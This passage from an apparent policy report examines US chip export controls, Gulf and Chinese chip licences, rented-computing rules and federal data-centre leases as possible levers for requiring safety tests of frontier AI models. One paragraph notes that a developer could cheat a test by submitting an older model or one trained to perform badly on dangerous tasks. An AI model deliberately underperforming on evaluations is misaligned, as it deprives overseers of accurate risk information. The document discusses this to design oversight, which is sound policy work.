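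These duties were about security, and none involved testing a model for safety, although Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to favour buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". Mayer Brown (2025) lists the main measures as tighter chip controls, controls on closed weights, licensing for most countries and a security framework for buyers. The rule used the size of a training run as a rough sign of danger, so the government could control a model's weights without learning what the model could do.

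Most of the rule was due to apply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies. The rule had put countries such as Poland, which had faced no chip restrictions before January, in its second tier.

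The withdrawal was only a press release, and the rule itself remained in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked Congress's auditors whether the announcement itself legally counted as a rule. Pillsbury observes that companies had to decide how much risk to take in complying. The bureau did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, as part of new controls on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

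### The Gulf agreements

Two days after the bureau dropped the Diffusion Rule, the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. They planned a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). A preliminary deal would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). Under the Diffusion Rule, trusted operators would have had to own most of those chips, because the national cap was far too low to cover them.

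The UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Saudi Arabia also linked investment to its talks on technology. In November 2025 its crown prince raised the country's pledged US investment from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements that the bureau would oversee.

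The approvals covered far fewer chips than had been promised. Even if "hundreds of thousands" means only 200,000, G42's approval covered less than a fifth of the chips in the preliminary deal. A licence also sets only a maximum and doesn't prove that the chips were delivered. The government has not published a running count of the chips that have reached either country, so outsiders can't tell whether investment and chips are arriving in the proportions the two sides agreed. Investment pledges are even harder to check, since a government can count spending it would have made anyway.

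On July 10, 2026 the bureau went much further and let many buyers in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. They fall into three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, though the bureau said it would look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. G42 and Core42 can keep their status after April without reapplying if they "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define that phrase.

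The bureau justified the change partly by the UAE's commitment to export controls, but also cited the country's "key role" in the war with Iran and its investments in the United States. Freifeld reports that the UAE became the only member of its new export group that does not belong to the international export control regimes. Senator Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company connected to President Trump. The public evidence doesn't establish that the purchase affected the decision. But officials who can trade chips for almost anything are harder to hold to a security purpose, and they could also trade away a testing requirement.

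### Checking on chips after delivery

The bureau has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to look for smuggling. Buyers who don't need a licence must still obey the rules on forbidden users and uses. Morgan Lewis says some Emirati companies have built compliance systems to meet the tougher security requirements of earlier approvals. These systems include physical security, cybersecurity and measures against diversion to other countries.

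An inspector can count servers, but finding out who uses them remotely is harder. A Chinese company could rent computing through a firm registered elsewhere, so the operator has to trace who owns the customer. G42's early licences were contentious inside the US government because of concern that it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the July rule leaves no individual application to argue about. Officials can also no longer add a condition when they see something worrying.

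The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire in April 2027, which restores some of that leverage, because a company that wants more chips after that date has a reason to behave well until then. The American companies' approvals have no expiry date. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide whether to add another buyer to the list, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule's criteria are the company's compliance record and American national security and foreign policy interests, and it contains nothing about testing models.

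Unusually for a chip approval, the July list includes companies that build frontier models. Of the eight companies listed, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had testing agreements with CAISI; the other four, all American, had none but were still allowed licence-free chips. Anthropic had an agreement but wasn't on the list, though it can rent computing from companies that are. The Commerce Department runs both the licensing bureau and CAISI, so it could have made a testing agreement a condition of licence-free chips without involving another department.

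### A worldwide draft that lasted 15 days

The bureau tried again to write a global rule and sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported the draft's withdrawal on March 13.

According to Fudan University, leaks suggested that the draft would set requirements by the size of a project, whatever the country. A buyer of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, Nvidia's leading chips at the time, would have had a simplified licensing process. A medium-sized project would have needed the government's approval before applying for a licence. If a single company wanted more than 200,000 chips in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. The draft would thus have extended the kind of deal the UAE made to other countries.

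Cluster size is a sensible starting point for licence conditions if the worry is dangerous models, because only a large cluster can train a frontier model quickly. But the leaked conditions for the largest projects concerned security and money, so a developer could have met them without testing anything. Fudan's researchers also expected that applicants would have to disclose their customers and even their models' architecture, but they based this on their understanding of how such reviews work, not on a leaked term.

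Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 per cent and AMD's 2 per cent when the plan became public. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the plan could help keep technology from spreading but objected that it was too broad and that the administration might want to use licences as "negotiation leverage with allies". In July 2026 the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule.

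The administration preferred to promote exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which helps groups of American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. In March 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would accept proposals for 90 days from April 1. A package can include chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Some groups must cover every layer and be ready to sell at any time, while others can form for a single deal and supply only what that deal needs. The Commerce Secretary chooses the groups after consulting other departments.

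Companies in the programme must still follow the export rules. The programme is a weaker lever than a licence because companies can do without the help the government offers. But when a package includes a model, the model's developer becomes part of the deal, and the department could reasonably refuse to promote a model that its own centre had not tested. Foreign customers might even welcome the test, since they have few ways to examine a frontier model themselves. The programme's published description mentions cybersecurity measures but no test of the model for dangerous abilities.

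### Lighter licensing for more secure chips

Other proposals would reward security features built into the chip. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, starts from a weakness in the Diffusion Rule. The licence-free allowance of 1,700 H100s a year applied to each company, so a smuggler could have set up ten shell companies for a few thousand dollars each and bought 17,000 chips a year.

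Burga would cut the allowance to 200 chips per buyer in countries with a higher risk of smuggling, but keep the full 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. The same ten shell companies could then buy only 2,000 uncertified chips. They could still buy 17,000 certified ones, but those would be harder to smuggle unnoticed.

To earn the certificate, a chip would have to help its maker and the bureau verify its location, become much less useful for forbidden purposes, or both. It would also have to resist tampering. Location checks could start soon because current chips already support them. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Abu Dhabi takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, almost 6,000 kilometres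 away, would take about 60 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed up the signal, and would have to extract the chip's secret key to answer from somewhere closer.

The owner could also disconnect the chip to hide it, but the bureau would know from the lost contact where to send an inspector. Features that limit a chip's use are less mature. One could require a licence code that the maker renews regularly. Another could slow the chip's connections to chips outside its original set, which would make it hard to assemble a large training cluster.

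Customers may distrust a tracking feature as they distrusted key recovery. Burga replies that a timed message reveals only a rough location and none of the customer's data. That is far less intrusive than a spare key to private messages, though a foreign army might still object. Burga also cites a more successful case from encryption. In 2016 the bureau exempted sensitive data from normal export rules if companies encrypted it to a high standard, and the large American cloud providers now advertise that they meet that standard.

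The proposal relies on an allowance from the Diffusion Rule, so the bureau would have to attach it to something else today. It could use its new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that officials see a high risk of diversion in these countries, and Burga had earlier named all of them except Brazil as risky. Bills in both houses of Congress took a blunter approach in May 2025 and would have required location checks in all controlled chips.

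None of this would make a model safer, because a developer could still train a dangerous model on a chip verified to be in Abu Dhabi.

### Could a licence require a safety test?

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a broader bargain called "Chips for Peace". Countries that regulated frontier AI for safety would share in its benefits, and those that didn't would lose access to the chips they needed. Governments would have to pass laws, which takes years. Under a narrower condition, a data centre operator receiving more than, say, 50,000 advanced chips would promise to rent large clusters only to developers that gave CAISI their frontier models, including versions without safeguards, 30 days before release.

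The bureau probably has the legal power to make safety testing a condition of chip licences. Burga argues that the Export Control Reform Act lets it set conditions for licences, and the bureau can change its rules without the usual public comment period. The Diffusion Rule treated powerful models as a security risk in their own right, and a condition about models trained on exported chips would follow the same logic. The legal case would be weaker if officials used a shipment to Abu Dhabi to demand tests of a model trained in Texas, but a company that needs another licence next year may not want to challenge the demand in court.

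The shortage of evaluators is a bigger problem. Burga describes the bureau as chronically short of money and staff, and suggests that chip makers should prove their own security features work, for example by hiring independent testers. CAISI is also too small to test every model in every foreign data centre, but it wouldn't have to, because only a few companies build frontier models and one test could satisfy the condition for every data centre where a developer rents computing. The bureau could also accept tests by Britain's institute, which has more money and may be preferred by a government that doesn't want American officials examining its models.

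A licence condition could spoil CAISI's relations with developers, who would be more guarded if they could lose a data centre over a bad result. The condition should therefore require only that the test takes place, and any restriction on release should be a separate decision. This would secure access for testing without making anyone behave more safely, but the government would at least have the results.

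Buyers have few other suppliers for now. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell nearly all of them in China. The bureau had also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might break American rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. CSIS shows that allied governments have much weaker export powers than the United States, but American rules cover so many foreign-made chips that a buyer can't just order the same product elsewhere. Strict controls could still encourage foreign companies to design American parts out of their products, and Huawei's chip shortage will eventually end.

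A testing condition would give customers less reason to leave than a tracking chip or a cap on purchases would. The data-centre owner would lose little unless an important tenant refused the condition. The sums are also large enough to matter. At Burga's price of $25,000 for an older H100, 35,000 chips are worth $875 million, more than four times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. Blackwell chips cost more.

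A buyer's best alternative to accepting a licence condition may be to wait for US policy to change. The US government dropped the Diffusion Rule after four months and the 2026 draft after 15 days, and the UAE ended up with better terms than either would have given it. Countries that saw this will be slow to accept a burdensome condition, but G42 and Core42 have less time to wait because their approvals end on April 6, 2027. The Commerce Department could ask for a testing condition when the companies apply for renewal.

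## Chip licences and rented computing for China

American officials attach security conditions to chip exports to the Gulf largely to keep the chips out of China. But since January 2026 they have been willing to license some advanced chips for China, for a price. The approved buyers include companies that develop their own AI models, so a licence could impose a testing condition directly on a developer. However, two rival governments must approve each sale, and the United States controls these chips because it wants to slow Chinese AI.

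The controls began in October 2022, and officials have tightened them unevenly since. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking machines. The Diffusion Rule would have kept China in its lowest tier. The Trump administration then began to sell exceptions. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from two weaker chips. In December President Trump let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to "approved customers" for a 25 per cent charge, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported.

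### The January 2026 rule

On January 15, 2026, the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to ship such chips to China and Macau and began reviewing them case by case. According to the Federal Register (2026), a chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are both under these limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer can't qualify by designing a new chip just under the limits.

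The rule also caps exports of a chip to China at half the amount American customers have received, measured in computing power. If Americans have bought a million H200s, Chinese companies may buy at most 500,000. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from equally advanced chips for American users.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users or for weapons of mass destruction. It must describe the site's physical security and give the bureau the buyer's procedures for checking who uses the chips. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must list the expected remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

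One term does concern AI models. A buyer that rents out computing must ensure that nobody gives the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a tenant from publishing its weights, as DeepSeek does. The term restricts who may have a model but does not require anyone to check whether the model is dangerous.

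Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test a sample of chips that it selects itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It checks that the chips' processing speed, memory and connections do not exceed the figures in the licence application. It does not test AI models, so its results cannot show what the buyer will train.

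The stop in the United States also lets the government collect its 25 per cent. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can charge a tariff when H200s arrive for testing from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. Without the stop, Nvidia could ship the chips straight to China, but the government could not legally take its share, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

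### Many licences and few deliveries

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by January, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. China's customs service blocked the chips that month. Two weeks later Beijing conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them. By then, according to a report relayed in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026), a US security review was holding up the licences and Chinese customers would not order until they knew the conditions, so the two million orders were evidently not firm.

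In May the Commerce Department cleared about ten companies, with a reported cap of 75,000 chips each. Ten companies buying the maximum would have received little more than a third of the chips in the January orders. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) found that no chips had shipped by mid-May. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed the Chinese government, which he said wanted to keep investment in its own chip industry. In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had arrived.

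ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 chips each. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing told companies to keep the chips outside the mainland, but it allowed them in Hong Kong, where mainland engineers can use them over a network. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the licences still applied.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government earned about $600 million from those sales.

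The same article cites an earlier report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure of $2.4 billion, which would buy only 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price Burga gave for an H100, an older chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or one of the numbers is wrong.

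Beijing also reportedly feared that the chips had acquired hidden vulnerabilities while passing through American territory. The laboratory stop therefore has a drawback similar to that of the escrowed encryption of the 1990s, because a foreign buyer cannot be sure what the US government did to the product on the way. The laboratory is private and examines only a sample, but that would do little to reassure a Chinese security official.

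### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies may be able to rent chips that they cannot buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A developer in Beijing could therefore train a model on restricted chips in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence for the rental.

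An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of that gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips, and that it counts linked data centres together.

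Suppose a Japanese company has 2,000 H100s in Osaka and rents 500 of them to a Chinese developer. Each chip scores about 15,800, so the tenant's share is 7.9 million and the company needs no licence for it. The developer then rents 300 more from the company's second centre in Tokyo. If the two centres share work as a single system, the tenant's total is 12.6 million, which is over the threshold. The company now needs a licence for the change of use, even if the chips arrived years ago. Once Nvidia knows about the tenant, it also needs a licence to send more chips to either site.

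The developer cannot avoid the rule by signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary's parent is still in China. It could use the chips to run product recommendations for a shopping site, because the rule exempts that use. If the developer had been renting all 800 chips before November 19, the Japanese company would have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

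The threshold is low, equal to about 760 H100s or 571 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. At full theoretical speed, those chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that President Biden's order required companies to report. A low threshold makes sense if a developer might rent from several operators that do not know about one another, though the developer could still assemble a large total from many small rentals.

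The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licensing rules.

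The rule's stated aim, quoted by Johnson, is to "undermine the ability" of companies from embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips. It does not offer those companies an easier licence in exchange for submitting a model to a safety test. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so anyone who wanted to add such an offer might have to persuade them too. Morrison Foerster thinks companies could contest some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, and the bureau's earlier advice gives this view some support.

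### Smuggling and the people who look for it

A buyer who lies can evade the licensing controls, for example by having a company in a third country buy the chips and send them on. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of doing this. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

At $25,000 each, $12 billion would buy 480,000 chips, though the deals probably include fewer because newer chips cost more. If a tenth of the 480,000 reached China, that would be 48,000 chips, more than twice what ByteDance and Tencent first received legally. If none did, the case would show only how hard it is to trace chips after a sale.

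The January rule relies on exporters to certify facts about their own customers, which gives Congress a reason to ask who checks the exporters.

Smuggled chips may also reach China through server makers. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Cases like these cannot be used to estimate total smuggling, because prosecutors find only some of it and an indictment does not prove that smuggling took place.

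The bureau was already short of staff and expected the January rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year, so it has to rely heavily on companies. In July 2026, Nvidia removed more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers. The cut may have reflected real caution, but it also suggests the earlier list was far too long.

Tips from insiders could help catch chip smugglers. In May the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Employees already report their companies under the False Claims Act for a share of the money recovered. But a warehouse worker in Singapore would have more to fear from reporting an employer than a worker in the United States, because American law may not reach that employer.

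### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Chips that reported their own location would give the bureau information without many more inspectors. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to tell whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination.

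The bill lets the department choose the method, which could be timed signals like those in Burga's proposal, inspections of data centres or statements from companies. These methods differ greatly in strength, and the Pentagon learned from its own suppliers that company statements can be unreliable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the House version calls for "periodic" inspections, which would let a smuggler prepare if the dates were predictable. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sound, and unannounced inspections would address it.

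Timed signals are harder to prepare for, but they require the chip to be online. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, argues that inspections are a useful alternative for data centres that stay offline for security.

Manufacturers disagree in public about whether the signals would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, but he took part in the technical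 talks he described.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26. In July, *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that senators would add it and two other China chip bills to the annual defence bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the final defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet settled the defence bill's text.

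Location checks would help with smuggling but not with renting, because someone in Shenzhen can use a chip in Osaka without moving it. The checks might also lead to more exports. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) suggested that better security could let partner countries receive larger shipments with less delay.

### Could chips buy safety tests from Chinese developers?

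CAISI tested DeepSeek's models only after the company had published their weights. Early access would be especially valuable with developers that publish their weights, because they could fix any flaws testers found before anyone could download the models.

The United States could offer chips in exchange for safety testing. For example, ByteDance might receive its 75,000 H200s in fifteen batches of 5,000, with each batch after the first depending on a test. The company would have to give an agreed tester its newest model, including a version without safeguards, 30 days before release. This would avoid the mistake of the 1996 encryption deal, which rewarded companies before they had kept their commitments.

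Chinese developers want the chips. They reportedly ordered two million H200s, ten times the 200,000 AI chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Huawei has had time to expand since then, and orders exaggerate demand when buyers expect rationing. Still, AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies' need for computing was growing even as Beijing restricted imports.

The administration could also get a test without giving up much. It has already decided that it can sell H200s to China for money, so asking for a test as well would add no security risk from the chips themselves. It could even cut its charge from 25 to 20 per cent in return. At $25,000 a chip, that would save Nvidia and ByteDance about $94 million between them on 75,000 chips, which might well cover the cost of a short delay.

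The simple bargaining model leaves the decision to the firm, but ByteDance can accept only if the Chinese government also agrees. The government has held back chips that came with no safety condition. It drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres in June 2026, and Huawei may lose an order for every H200 that a Chinese company installs. Beijing is apparently willing to let its developers go short of chips for a while to build up its own industry.

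Beijing would be even less willing to let American officials examine an unreleased Chinese model without safeguards, because it would assume that anything CAISI learned could reach the NSA. The two governments might accept testing by a third country's institute, or let the developer run an agreed set of tests and share the results. Testing by the developer would be easier to negotiate, but the United States would be relying on the developer's own account, as it did under President Biden's reporting order.

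A developer could also cheat by submitting an older model or one it had trained to perform badly on dangerous tasks. If it later published the weights, testers could compare them with what they had received, but they could not do this for a model that stayed inside the company or went to the army. If the bureau discovered the deception, it could refuse the next batch of chips but could not get back those it had already allowed into China.

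Rented computing is therefore a better thing to offer in exchange for testing. The owner of a data centre in Osaka can cut off a tenant, and American officials can put pressure on the owner through its next chip order. The owner also knows how much computing the tenant has used. If a developer rented thousands of chips for six months and then submitted a small model, those records would give testers a reason to ask what else the developer had trained. The November rule requires a licence for large rentals, and the bureau could make that licence depend on testing.

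Giving Chinese companies more computing in return for safety testing would conflict with the purpose of the rule, which is to stop them from training advanced models on American chips at all. A company could pass a safety test and then use the same chips for military work. Supporters of strict controls would reasonably object that the United States would be helping a rival in return for test results it might not be able to trust. If Chinese models become dangerous, a smaller supply of chips may limit the harm more than testing would.

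The administration has weakened that objection by permitting H200 sales to China in return for a 25 per cent tariff, which does not reduce any danger the chips pose. But once chips are open to negotiation, Chinese negotiators will ask for better ones, and officials who want a safety agreement may feel pressure to supply them. The chip bills in Congress would limit what those officials could offer.

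H200 licences are unlikely to secure early access on these terms, since Beijing has not wanted most of the chips even without a testing requirement. A smaller request attached to rented computing has a better chance. For instance, Chinese developers who rent computing could be asked to share the results of their own tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. China has its own reasons to prevent a biological attack, and the developers could share these results without giving up their model weights.

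## Federal land, cloud services and public computing

American AI developers need chips, electricity and data centres, and few own everything they use. A government that supplies some of these, or has power over the companies that do, could ask for safety tests in exchange. The US government planned to do this in January 2025, when it offered federal land for data centres and wanted evaluators to examine the models inside them.

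### The lease terms in Executive Order 14141

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites to lease for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could produce a model about as good as the best of its time. The departments had until June 30 to choose the winning proposals. Construction was to start by January 1, 2026, with a target of running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

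Three of the required lease terms dealt directly with AI models:

- The owner or operator of the data centre had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". It had to cover models that anyone developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. The purpose was to assess risks to national security and other significant risks.
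- Companies had to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards, which expressly covered model weights. NIST and the institute would choose the standards.
- The owner or operator had to work with the government on regular assessments of what models developed at the site meant for national security. It also had to offer the government those models for national security work, at market rates or better.

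No lease term required anyone to publish evaluation results or share them with other developers. The leases did require companies to report their investors and to plan to rent spare computing capacity to start-ups.

The testing term applied even to a model that a developer had trained elsewhere and only ran at the site. A lease would also have given the government an enforceable contract, which CAISI's voluntary agreements probably aren't. But the order didn't say when evaluators would receive a model or whether they would get a version without safeguards, and it gave them no power to delay a release. The departments had to include the terms only so far as they served national security or the public interest, "as appropriate", which gave officials wide discretion to weaken them.

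The departments also had to consider applicants' proposed "safety and security measures" when choosing the winners. Applicants might have to describe the training they planned and how they would protect the site. The order thus made testing a minimum condition and gave applicants with stronger precautions an advantage in the selection.

The most expensive term was probably the requirement that companies obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour, including at night. This requirement had nothing to do with AI models, but in the simple bargaining model it made c, the cost of meeting the conditions, much larger than testing alone would have. It also tied the testing term to a climate policy that the next president opposed.

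### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order, including its testing terms, on July 23, 2025, after 190 days, through the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

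The new order also directed the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants, tax incentives or other support to large data-centre projects. Officials could have asked for a testing agreement with CAISI in return.

The Energy Department had already started searching for companies in April, while Biden's order was still in force. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites and kept the target of opening data centres by the end of 2027. Under the suggested lease terms, companies would pay for construction, grid upgrades and any liabilities. The department also asked about possible challenges, including cybersecurity, and whether companies might share computing with researchers, similar to the earlier term about start-ups.

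The day after the revocation, the Department of Energy chose four sites for development in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* describes the Idaho opportunity as a long-term lease without direct funding, under which applicants could offer computing to the government.

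Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power* reports that the department would judge proposals on technology, finance and plans for getting permits. Companies would take the land "as is, where is", meaning in its present condition, which is a serious term for former nuclear sites. The department was still bargaining, but mainly over who would pay for power and bear the risks of building.

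The table shows what had come of the main offers by late 2026.

| Site | Company chosen | Planned data centre | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | Groundbreaking in March 2026; first 0.8 gigawatts due in 2028 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Selected in July 2026; completion due in 2031 |
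| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Selected in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turned proposals down for the time being |

None of the chosen companies develops frontier models. Brookfield is an investment firm and Amentum is an engineering contractor, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Any developers that move in would be their tenants.

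*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes power plants, batteries and jobs at Paducah but does not mention testing AI models. NNSA (2026), the nuclear weapons agency that runs Savannah River, said any lease there would depend on "safety and security evaluations". It mentioned these alongside permits and other federal approvals, so it probably meant the safety of the site. A final lease could still contain an unannounced testing term, but neither announcement gives any reason to expect one.

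### The campus beyond the federal fence

Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant, was not among the four sites chosen in July 2025, yet it became the largest project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says SB Energy plans to build 10 gigawatts of new generation there, most of it from natural gas. A separate department fact sheet says the company will also pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The gas plants alone could not have met the clean-power term in Biden's order.

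In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of the campus for 20 years. In *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, Forster (2026) found it unclear whether its buildings would be on federal land at all. SB Energy filed papers for a planned share sale, which BNN Bloomberg reported in September in *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026), a local journalist's review of those papers, reports that the company expects to put most of the 17 buildings on non-federal land. By late October the permit records did not show that full-scale construction had begun.

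The federal government keeps some power over the private land. In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, SB Energy asked a federal permitting council for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit covering about 2,700 private acres. It said it needed no help from the Energy Department. The Corps could in theory demand a testing agreement before issuing the permit, but its own regulations require permit conditions to relate directly to the project's effects, and testing a language model is unrelated to filling a stream.

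Even on federal land, the testing term in Biden's order might not have applied to OpenAI. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres, so it would have had to sign the memorandum. It probably could not have handed over its tenant's model unless its lease with OpenAI provided for that. Under the order, companies were expected to cooperate in this way, and the owner and operator could be different firms, but a developer that was neither had no separate duty.

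Pike County (2026), where the campus will stand, drafted its own terms more carefully. Its proposal defines "the Company" to include tenants, operators and later owners as well as SB Energy. In return for a 15-year property tax exemption on each building, the company would pay about $5.4 million a year for every building in operation, plus $120 million by September 2029 whether or not anything was running. The payments would total $1.5 billion for 17 buildings. The county was still asking for public comments in November, and SB Energy had not signed, but a federal testing term could copy the broad definition and the fixed dates.

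### Long leases and scarce power

A lease can outlast several presidents, so the officials who sign it have unusual influence. If the departments had signed leases under Biden's order, the testing duties would have remained as contract terms after the order was revoked. The new administration could still have ignored breaches or agreed to delete the terms. But it controlled the process from the first week, and no company had signed a lease by July.

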